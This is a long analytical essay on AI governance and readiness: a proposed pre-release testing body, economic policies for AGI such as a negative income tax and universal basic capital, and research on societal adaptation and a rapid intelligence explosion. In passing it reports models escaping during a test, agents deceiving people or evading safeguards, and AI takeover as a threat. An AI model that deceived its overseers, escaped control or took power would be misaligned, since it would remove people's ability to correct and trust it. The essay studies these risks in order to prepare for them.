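Hassabis would also encourage labs to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund safety research adequately. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, and whether agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. They would also check that a model produces readable reasoning, as Shah and Dragan want. The labs would help design the tests at first, but a lab that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, so Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own secret tests.

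The mandatory version of Hassabis's plan would bar a model that failed the assessment from sale in America, regardless of its developer's view, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves the final decision on a release to the company.

However, the plan allows "up to 30 days" without setting a minimum, so a lab could hand over its model a week before launch, about as little time as OpenAI's staff had to test GPT-4o. A review before release also does little about dangers inside a lab, such as when OpenAI's models escaped during a test that same month.

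The definition of a frontier model could cause more trouble, because Hassabis wants the body to update its benchmarks as AI improves and would exempt every model below the frontier. If the qualifying score rises each year, a model that needed testing in 2026 could be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as useful to a criminal. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, today's cyber capabilities and much worse biological and nuclear threats could exist in open models beyond any government's control. The attackers that Britain's cyber agency described in November were already using cheap open models. The body could solve this by testing any model with a dangerous ability, even one far behind the best models.

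Open models would also be hard to keep out of the American market. A company that sells access to its model has customers and bank accounts that a government can reach, but anyone can download an open model from a server abroad. Manyika seems aware of the general problem, since he told Curi he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis". Hassabis hopes an American body would lead other countries to agree on shared standards.

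Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. An agency would depend less on the goodwill of the companies it regulates. An industry-funded body could probably pay experts more and start sooner, and Hassabis hoped to have his running before the end of 2026.

The tests would be safety evaluation, while persuading a government to create an institution to run them is readiness work. Neither would deal with unemployment. Hassabis ends his essay by asking what economic models people will need after AGI, and says technologists should not answer this alone.

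### Eleven policies and four criteria

Two of his economists have at least begun. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies that societies could use to manage disruption from increasingly advanced and widespread AI. They use four criteria, each of which raises a fairly simple question:

- agency and democratic empowerment: do people gain control over their lives and their economy, or only an income?
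- welfare and resilience: does the policy keep people secure when something goes wrong?
- durability across scenarios: does it still work if AI changes the economy much more, or much less, than expected?
- feasibility and implementation: could a real government pass it and run it?

The first criterion is the most distinctive. An economist who looked only at incomes would call a policy a success if it kept everyone fed and housed, even if it left them dependent on a handful of companies.

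A Google DeepMind research paper, also titled *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies across a range of scenarios. These run from mild shocks, in which people might take longer to find a new job, to a theoretical limit at which the economy no longer needs human labour. The paper recommends a negative income tax as the central policy, supplemented by targeted industrial policy (government support for chosen industries). Governments would introduce the measures in phases, as part of a "least regret" strategy.

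In decision theory, a policy's regret is the difference between its outcome and that of the best available policy in the same circumstances. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that unemployment insurance scores 8 in a mild shock and 1 in an economy without work, while a universal basic income scores 3 and 8. The worst-case regret is then 7 for unemployment insurance and 5 for the basic income. A negative income tax that scored 7 and 6 would not be the best policy in either case, but its worst-case regret would be only 2, so a government that can't tell which future is coming might sensibly choose it.

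The paper reached its assessments with "an automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology", so AI agents apparently did much of the judging. Agents can apply the same instructions to all 24 policies in every scenario, and researchers can change an assumption and run the whole exercise again, which would be too much work for a panel of economists. But nobody has observed an economy without human labour, so the agents have no data on how any policy performs in one. They also learned from much the same books and articles, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten economists who trained in different traditions. If most writing about negative income taxes is favourable, for example, the agents may simply be repeating that view.

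### A negative income tax and shares for everyone

Applying the four criteria to two very different policies, the negative income tax and universal basic capital, helps show how the criteria can conflict. This comparison leaves aside any scores in the essay. Under universal basic capital, the government gives people assets such as shares, and they live off the dividends. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article from the research group Epoch AI, compares universal basic capital with other ways of sharing the gains from AI.

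A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Suppose the government guarantees $15,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $15,000, someone who earns $10,000 receives a payment of $10,000, and payments stop at earnings of $30,000.

Universal basic capital does better than a negative income tax on agency and democratic empowerment. A negative income tax lets people spend the money as they like, but they depend on the government to keep paying it. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry about such payments. Democracy and the welfare state may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could organise and strike. If nobody needs human labour, governments and companies may lose their reason to keep supporting people. Shareholders, by contrast,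 have votes in the company and a legal claim on its profits, even if it moves abroad.

The worry may be exaggerated. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support many people whose labour the market doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. Millions of small shareholders may also find it hard to act together, so a sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns the shares on everyone's behalf, could have more influence over a company.

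**Welfare and resilience.** The negative income tax is probably better at first, because it sends money to the people who need it. It also pays people when their wages fall. If a translator's earnings drop from $40,000 to $20,000, she gets $5,000 under the scheme above, while unemployment insurance would usually pay her nothing because she still has work. The policy therefore fits Imas's prediction that wages will fall first.

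Shares pay the translator and her richest client the same dividend. They also have to be worth a lot before anyone can live on the income. At a yield of 3 per cent, a person needs $500,000 of shares to receive $15,000 a year, and giving that much to 300 million people would take $150 trillion. A government would have to build up to it over many years, or hope that AI made the shares far more valuable. Companies might also cut dividends after a crash in share prices, just as people were losing their jobs.

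The negative income tax and universal basic capital both hold up fairly well across scenarios, for different reasons. In a mild shock, few extra people qualify for the negative income tax, so it costs little more. If work disappears entirely, everyone without other income receives the full guarantee, and the scheme becomes very close to a basic income without a new law. But the government could no longer pay for it by taxing wages and would need to tax capital or something else. Universal basic capital spends a great deal on people who don't need it if AI changes little, but its dividends should grow if more of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital.

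**Feasibility and implementation.** The negative income tax again does best because tax authorities already know what most people earn, although they would have to pay quickly enough to help someone whose income had just collapsed. Universal basic capital requires the government to buy or take a huge number of shares and to decide whether people may sell them. If people can sell, some will do so too early and end up with nothing. A ban on selling would protect them better but give them less control, improving the policy on one criterion while worsening it on another.

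### How far a ranking depends on judgement

Scoring verdicts like these shows how easily a ranking can change. The scores below, from one to five, are invented but roughly follow the comparison above.

| | Negative income tax | Universal basic capital |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and democratic empowerment | 2 | 4 |
| Welfare and resilience | 4 | 3 |
| Durability across scenarios | 4 | 4 |
| Feasibility and implementation | 4 | 2 |
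| Average with equal weights | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Average with double weight on agency | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Average without feasibility | 3.3 | 3.7 |

With equal weights, the negative income tax scores slightly higher than the other policies. Doubling the weight on agency or ignoring feasibility would put universal basic capital first. Even with equal weights, one more point for its feasibility would produce a tie, and two reasonable economists could easily differ by a point.

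Data can't settle the weights, because they express what people value. Someone who most fears poverty should weight welfare heavily, while someone who most fears rule by a few rich companies should weight agency heavily. Cave's essay on utopia is therefore more relevant to the economics than it first appears. Publishing each policy's scores separately is more useful than a single ranking, because readers can then apply their own weights.

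The criteria also overlap. A policy that keeps people secure through a crisis may score well on both resilience and durability, so an average could count the same strength twice. Feasibility differs from the other three criteria because a policy that no parliament will pass helps nobody. But feasibility can change quickly. Governments often do things in an emergency that they had called impossible a year earlier, so a low score today is a poor reason to stop designing a policy.

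Scoring policies one at a time also does not show how well they work together. A government could start with a negative income tax and gradually buy shares for its citizens as the economy changed. Anthropic arranges its proposals in a similar order, but by level of unemployment. At 10 per cent, it would expand unemployment insurance and add support for particular industries. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, it would consider basic income, sovereign wealth funds and ways of sharing equity, though it says it is less certain what would work then.

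Trammell and Ho, who wrote their article three months before the Institute opened, suggest a different way to think about the choice. They treat it as a version of the familiar argument over whether to give poor people cash or food stamps. People who receive cash could buy shares with it if they wanted the security, so a government needs a reason to give them shares instead. Trammell and Ho offer three:

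- people may save too little, because they are used to a world in which they can always earn a living
- widespread ownership may protect everyone, including those who own little, from a small group with too much power
- the state may be able to buy and manage the assets more cheaply than millions of individuals could

The review doesn't say which policy is best. To show how far the idea of control could go, it describes giving citizens devices that could shut down the machines they own, much as workers today can go on strike. It acknowledges the immense risks of getting this wrong.

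Trammell and Ho also set aside how a government would raise the money after AGI, which may be the hardest part of either policy. They warn that fewer options may be politically feasible over time, even as technology creates new ways to give people control. If AI makes the owners of capital richer and everyone else's labour less valuable, the owners will have more power to block a tax on capital or a transfer of shares. A government that delays universal basic capital because it looks difficult may be unable to introduce it by the time people need it.

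## Two outside proposals for what preparation should cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide what their own readiness staff study. Two papers by researchers outside those programmes start instead from what society might need, so they can be used to check the labs' choices. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses how people can live with dangerous capabilities that have already spread. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses what to do if technology changes too fast for people to adapt in the usual way.

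### Why capabilities get harder to limit

AI companies mostly deal with dangerous capabilities by changing the model or restricting who can use it. They filter its answers, train it to refuse some requests, or release it to a few customers first. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to become less practical as training gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

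A government can monitor a few large companies, but it would struggle to monitor thousands of small ones, and most people wouldn't want it to inspect what individuals run on their own computers. It could limit regulation to the best models of the day, as Hassabis proposes, but older models would still be dangerous, so society would have to adapt to them anyway.

Safeguards also fail. A small team with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, users can trick a model into answering, and thieves can steal the weights. Some developers leave safeguards out on purpose. Limits on a model also get in the way of useful work. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it will also hinder a student or a vaccine researcher.

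Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more work on adaptation, which means changing the rest of society so that a capability does less harm once it has spread. Climate policy is divided in a similar way, as governments cut emissions but also build flood defences. The paper quotes an OECD estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

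In their account, harm from AI follows a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can adapt by intervening before any of the last three stages, through avoidance, defence and remedy respectively.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Such a group might want to shut down the electricity grid that supplies a hospital.

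Avoidance makes the group less likely or less able to attempt the attack. Governments could agree to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and get better at spotting intruders in important networks. Defence is meant to stop an attempted attack from succeeding. The grid's operator could use AI to find and patch flaws, and exchange warnings with other operators. Remedy deals with the consequences if the power goes off. The hospital then needs backup generators, the city needs to have practised restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme could spread the cost.

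The boundaries are a bit arbitrary. Spotting an intruder sounds more like defence than avoidance, and the paper acknowledges that people could map the same events onto the chain in several equally valid ways. The categories are still useful because they show a planner which stage has been neglected. Project Glasswing, for example, was nearly all defence and did little for organisations whose attackers got in through neglected weaknesses. A generator and paper records would help a hospital however the attackers got in.

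Remedy works less well for some other dangers. A country can rerun a manipulated election, as the paper also suggests, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered plague. When harm is irreversible, nearly all the effort has to go into avoidance and defence.

### Choosing among the responses

Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle for deciding what to do:

1. identify, forecast and assess the risks from advanced AI
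2. identify possible responses and assess those
3. put the chosen responses into practice and measure whether they work, then start again

They call a society resilient if it carries out this cycle well. Information for the first step could come from reports of accidents and large training runs, pre-release tests, and data on how people use AI. For the second step, researchers would compare each response's cost, the harm it prevents and the useful activity it obstructs. Controlled trials could help a health ministry find out whether generators or AI scanning software save more lives per pound.

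The third step may be the hardest. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. The paper's nine recommendations are partly meant to prevent a similar delay. They include public funding, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and staged releases that give everyone else time to prepare. The paper also calls for defenders to use the most advanced models while these are still more capable than any that attackers can get, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview.

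The framework gives a ministry good questions but no priorities, because by design it doesn't assess how likely its examples are or how well each response would work. The cycle also takes time, since its users have to see a risk coming, agree on a response and learn from the results, perhaps more than once.

### The argument for a century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, think there may not be enough time to prepare for AGI, which they define as AI that outperforms at least 90 per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, a hundred years of technological progress could happen in ten.

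The paper illustrates this with an imaginary history in which the century after 1925 is compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if everyone in the real twentieth century had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

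The argument starts with the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before, an increase of 2,400 per cent. On this estimate, AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort.

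That growth matters little while AI contributes only a small share of research. But the paper predicts that AI will match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades, and possibly well within one. If AI's effort kept growing at close to the same rate after that, it would soon far exceed the human contribution.

They then estimate how much research a century of progress would take, using a standard kind of model from growth economics:

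growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. The calculation goes as follows:

1. With research effort growing at 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4).
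2. To make technology improve ten times faster straight away, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is roughly 10.
3. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives an increase of about 620-fold.

In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model. This scenario assumes that training runs have stopped getting bigger and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvements to its own software. The paper puts the chance of such a cycle at roughly even. If it happens, research effort could grow a hundred-trillion-fold.

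The argument doesn't depend on precise inputs. The paper raises the requirement from about 620-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and even the conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand. The argument could still fail if the model is wrong, for example if extra thinking hardly speeds up research beyond some point.

### Doubts about the speed

Critics have objected that the comparison with human researchers is unfair because it credits AI with better computers and software every year, although human researchers get those too. The growth rates also depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would probably buy fewer chips, so two of the trends could slow together. MacAskill and Moorhouse had already argued that total research effort would still grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100.

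Experiments are a more serious problem. If half the time in a drug project goes on waiting for trial results, instantaneous thinking would only double its speed. The paper argues that AI could plan much more informative experiments, replace some with simulations, and make up for slow fields with very fast progress in mathematics and computer science. A hundred years of mathematics in ten would support the paper's headline claim by raising the average rate of progress, but it does less to support the paper's concerns about new pathogens, drone swarms and asteroid mines, which all require laboratories or factories. The paper also predicts that robots will build more factories and more robots, with industrial output eventually doubling every few years or even months, but human workers would have to build the first ones.

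The growth figures date from March 2025, when, as the paper acknowledged, the best AI systems still fell short on long, complex problems. Since then, AI has advanced very fast in mathematics, as the paper expected, with results such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. But the rest of the economy has barely changed, as Imas points out. Anthropic's employees also can't keep up with what their agents produce. This looks more like rapid progress in a few fields than a general explosion. It doesn't refute the prediction, which concerns the decade after AI matches human researchers, but it suggests that slow human decisions could hold back research as well as politics.

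### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if the way people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the difference between human extinction and the best possible civilisation. Nobody can measure this, but it shows how large a problem has to be to make their list:

- AI takeover: misaligned systems disempower the people trying to control them
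- highly destructive technologies: new bioweapons, swarms of insect-sized drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build things atom by atom
- concentration of power: a leader with a loyal automated army no longer needs anyone's support, or one company or country pulls far ahead of the rest
- value lock-in: surveillance, unbreakable commitments or permanently loyal AI let a regime preserve its values indefinitely
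- AI agents and digital minds: society has to decide who is liable for what agents do, and whether some AI systems deserve rights
- space governance: whoever reaches the resources of the Solar System first could come to dominate everyone else without fighting
- new competitive pressures: the least careful countries and companies grow fastest, and others copy them
- epistemic disruption: AI persuades people of falsehoods, or makes them so suspicious that they ignore good advice
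- abundance: AI makes the world much richer, but many people may not share in it
- unknown unknowns: developments that nobody has thought of yet

Epistemic disruption and abundance also include benefits that people could miss. In one cited experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

### What can wait for a superintelligence

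Many people who expect superintelligence think that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so the other problems wouldn't matter, and that people could ask an aligned one to solve those problems.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait, since there is little point in spending years searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far better. But they would start now on problems that will arise before an aligned superintelligence can help, or where some opportunity to act will be lost by then. They would also work early on getting superintelligent help to more people sooner, for example by changing the rules that stop officials from using advanced AI.

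Preparing for technology that reshapes people's preferences can mostly wait. A religious believer might one day use such technology to make himself almost incapable of doubt, and then do the same to his children. The authors expect the technology to come late, when superintelligent advice should be available, but they would like a few people to become experts in the meantime.

Preparation for an attempt by humans to seize power can't wait, because the attempt could come early. A president or the head of an AI company might succeed with only moderately capable AI, since people who already have some power start with an advantage that a rogue AI lacks. They would then probably control the superintelligence that arrived later. Limits on who can command automated soldiers or police therefore have to be in place before the technology is good enough to misuse.

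Ownership of resources in space may not become urgent for many years, but the chance to write fair rules could pass much sooner. The paper predicts major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years. The date is based mostly on private correspondence with senior international civil servants, so outsiders can't easily check it. It is still plausible that fair rules would have to come early, because a country that already owned the best asteroid mines would have little reason to share them.

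Uncertainty about who will win can also make agreement easier. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources from superintelligence over a one-in-five chance of getting everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that deal, and it may lose interest well before then if it becomes confident of winning.

### Recommended actions

Most of the authors' recommendations would improve decisions in general, so they could help with several challenges at once:

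- build AI tools early that check claims, make forecasts and advise policymakers
- decide what an AI system should do in a high-stakes conflict, such as when a president gives an order that may be unconstitutional
- let officials who do sensitive work use the best models
- agree on a trigger point that marks the start of the explosion, for example when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers
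- support responsible leaders, with AI researchers refusing as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines
- slow down the fastest period of change
- work out which rights digital minds should have, and restrict claims to resources in space

The researchers' boycott would have to happen before AI can do their jobs, because they will lose most of their influence after that. The trigger point would need a better definition, because counting agents' hours, as Anthropic has done, can exaggerate how much work the agents do.

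"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" suggests several ways to slow the explosion. A cautious country could build a big enough lead to take its time, or governments could require testing before release. The paper also suggests starting the explosion earlier by improving algorithms now, so that less room remains for a sudden jump later. Commenting on Forethought's 2025 announcement of the paper, Greg Colbourn called this "a terrible and reckless idea", because nobody knows when AI would begin to improve itself. He seems right, since misjudging that point could start the fastest period before anyone was ready for it.

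### Takeover and uncertainty

Colbourn mainly objected that the paper assumes people can align a superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible. He put the risk of takeover at about 90 per cent and thought the only practical answer was a global moratorium. On this view, preparing for the other challenges would be nearly pointless.

Moorhouse replied that work on the other challenges matters only if AI does not take over. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 1 per cent expects that work to matter in 99 cases out of 100, while someone who puts it at 60 per cent expects it to matter in 40. The second person should therefore value the work about 0.4 times as much as the first, which is still substantial. With Colbourn's figure of 90 per cent, the ratio falls to about 0.1.

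Colbourn answered that even this was too generous, because a moratorium would make the other work redundant. But a moratorium would need governments that understand the danger, can check each other's compliance, and trust each other enough to sign. Several of the paper's recommendations would help with that, so even someone as pessimistic as Colbourn has a reason to support them.

Another doubt is whether anyone can usefully plan for events this uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a planner in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the century's main problems. They reply that much of the preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes, and that it is "too late to buy home insurance" once smoke is coming under the door. They favour measures that would help in many futures.

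This is a good defence of training officials or building forecasting tools, but a weaker one of writing treaties. If the next space agreement also lasts 60 years, it could burden two generations with rules based on a bad guess. As a partial solution, the paper suggests making some rules temporary or having them take effect only if the space economy reaches, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's.

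### What the labs cover

The labs' published work touches on most of the grand challenges. Anthropic's agenda comes closest to the paper's range. Besides jobs and resilience, it covers whether AI will make surveillance cheaper or more effective, whether AI in military command systems favours the attacker, and whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. On takeover, Shah and Dragan's essay for the DeepMind Institute makes a specific proposal for keeping AI reasoning readable. According to Сизов (2026), in *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ*, they suggest that developers might have to limit how much computation a model can do in sequence without leaving a readable trace.

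The table below draws on the labs' research agendas, safety frameworks, policy papers and essays. An entry means the lab has at least raised the subject, and a dash means none of this material clearly deals with it.

| Grand challenge | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Tests for self-improvement | Control of AI-driven research | Readable reasoning |
| Destructive technologies | Cyber and biological thresholds | Cyber, biology, military command | Cyber and biological tests |
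| Concentration of power | Unequal access to agents | AI use concentrated in a few firms | Giant companies, citizens' control |
| Value lock-in | – | Surveillance | – |
| AI agents and digital minds | Delegation to agents | Law for agents, model welfare | Groups of agents, machine consciousness |
| Space governance (no lab) | – | – | – |
| Competitive pressures | Race for computing power | Crisis hotlines | Coordinated slowdown |
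| Epistemic disruption | Manipulation | Shared beliefs, critical thinking | Flattery by assistants |
| Abundance | Public wealth fund | $200 million research fund | Review of eleven policies |
| Unknown unknowns | Longer-term questions | Crisis rehearsals | – |

The entries on power mostly concern markets, incomes and access, rather than the paper's most extreme case, in which a single country, company or person ends up with almost all the power in the world. An AI company is an obvious candidate for that position, so outsiders may be better placed to study the danger than the company's own staff. The omission of space is easier to understand, since AI labs have no special knowledge of asteroid law. But the few specialists in that field may be writing rules that assume slow growth, and the labs could at least tell them how quickly they expect AI to advance.
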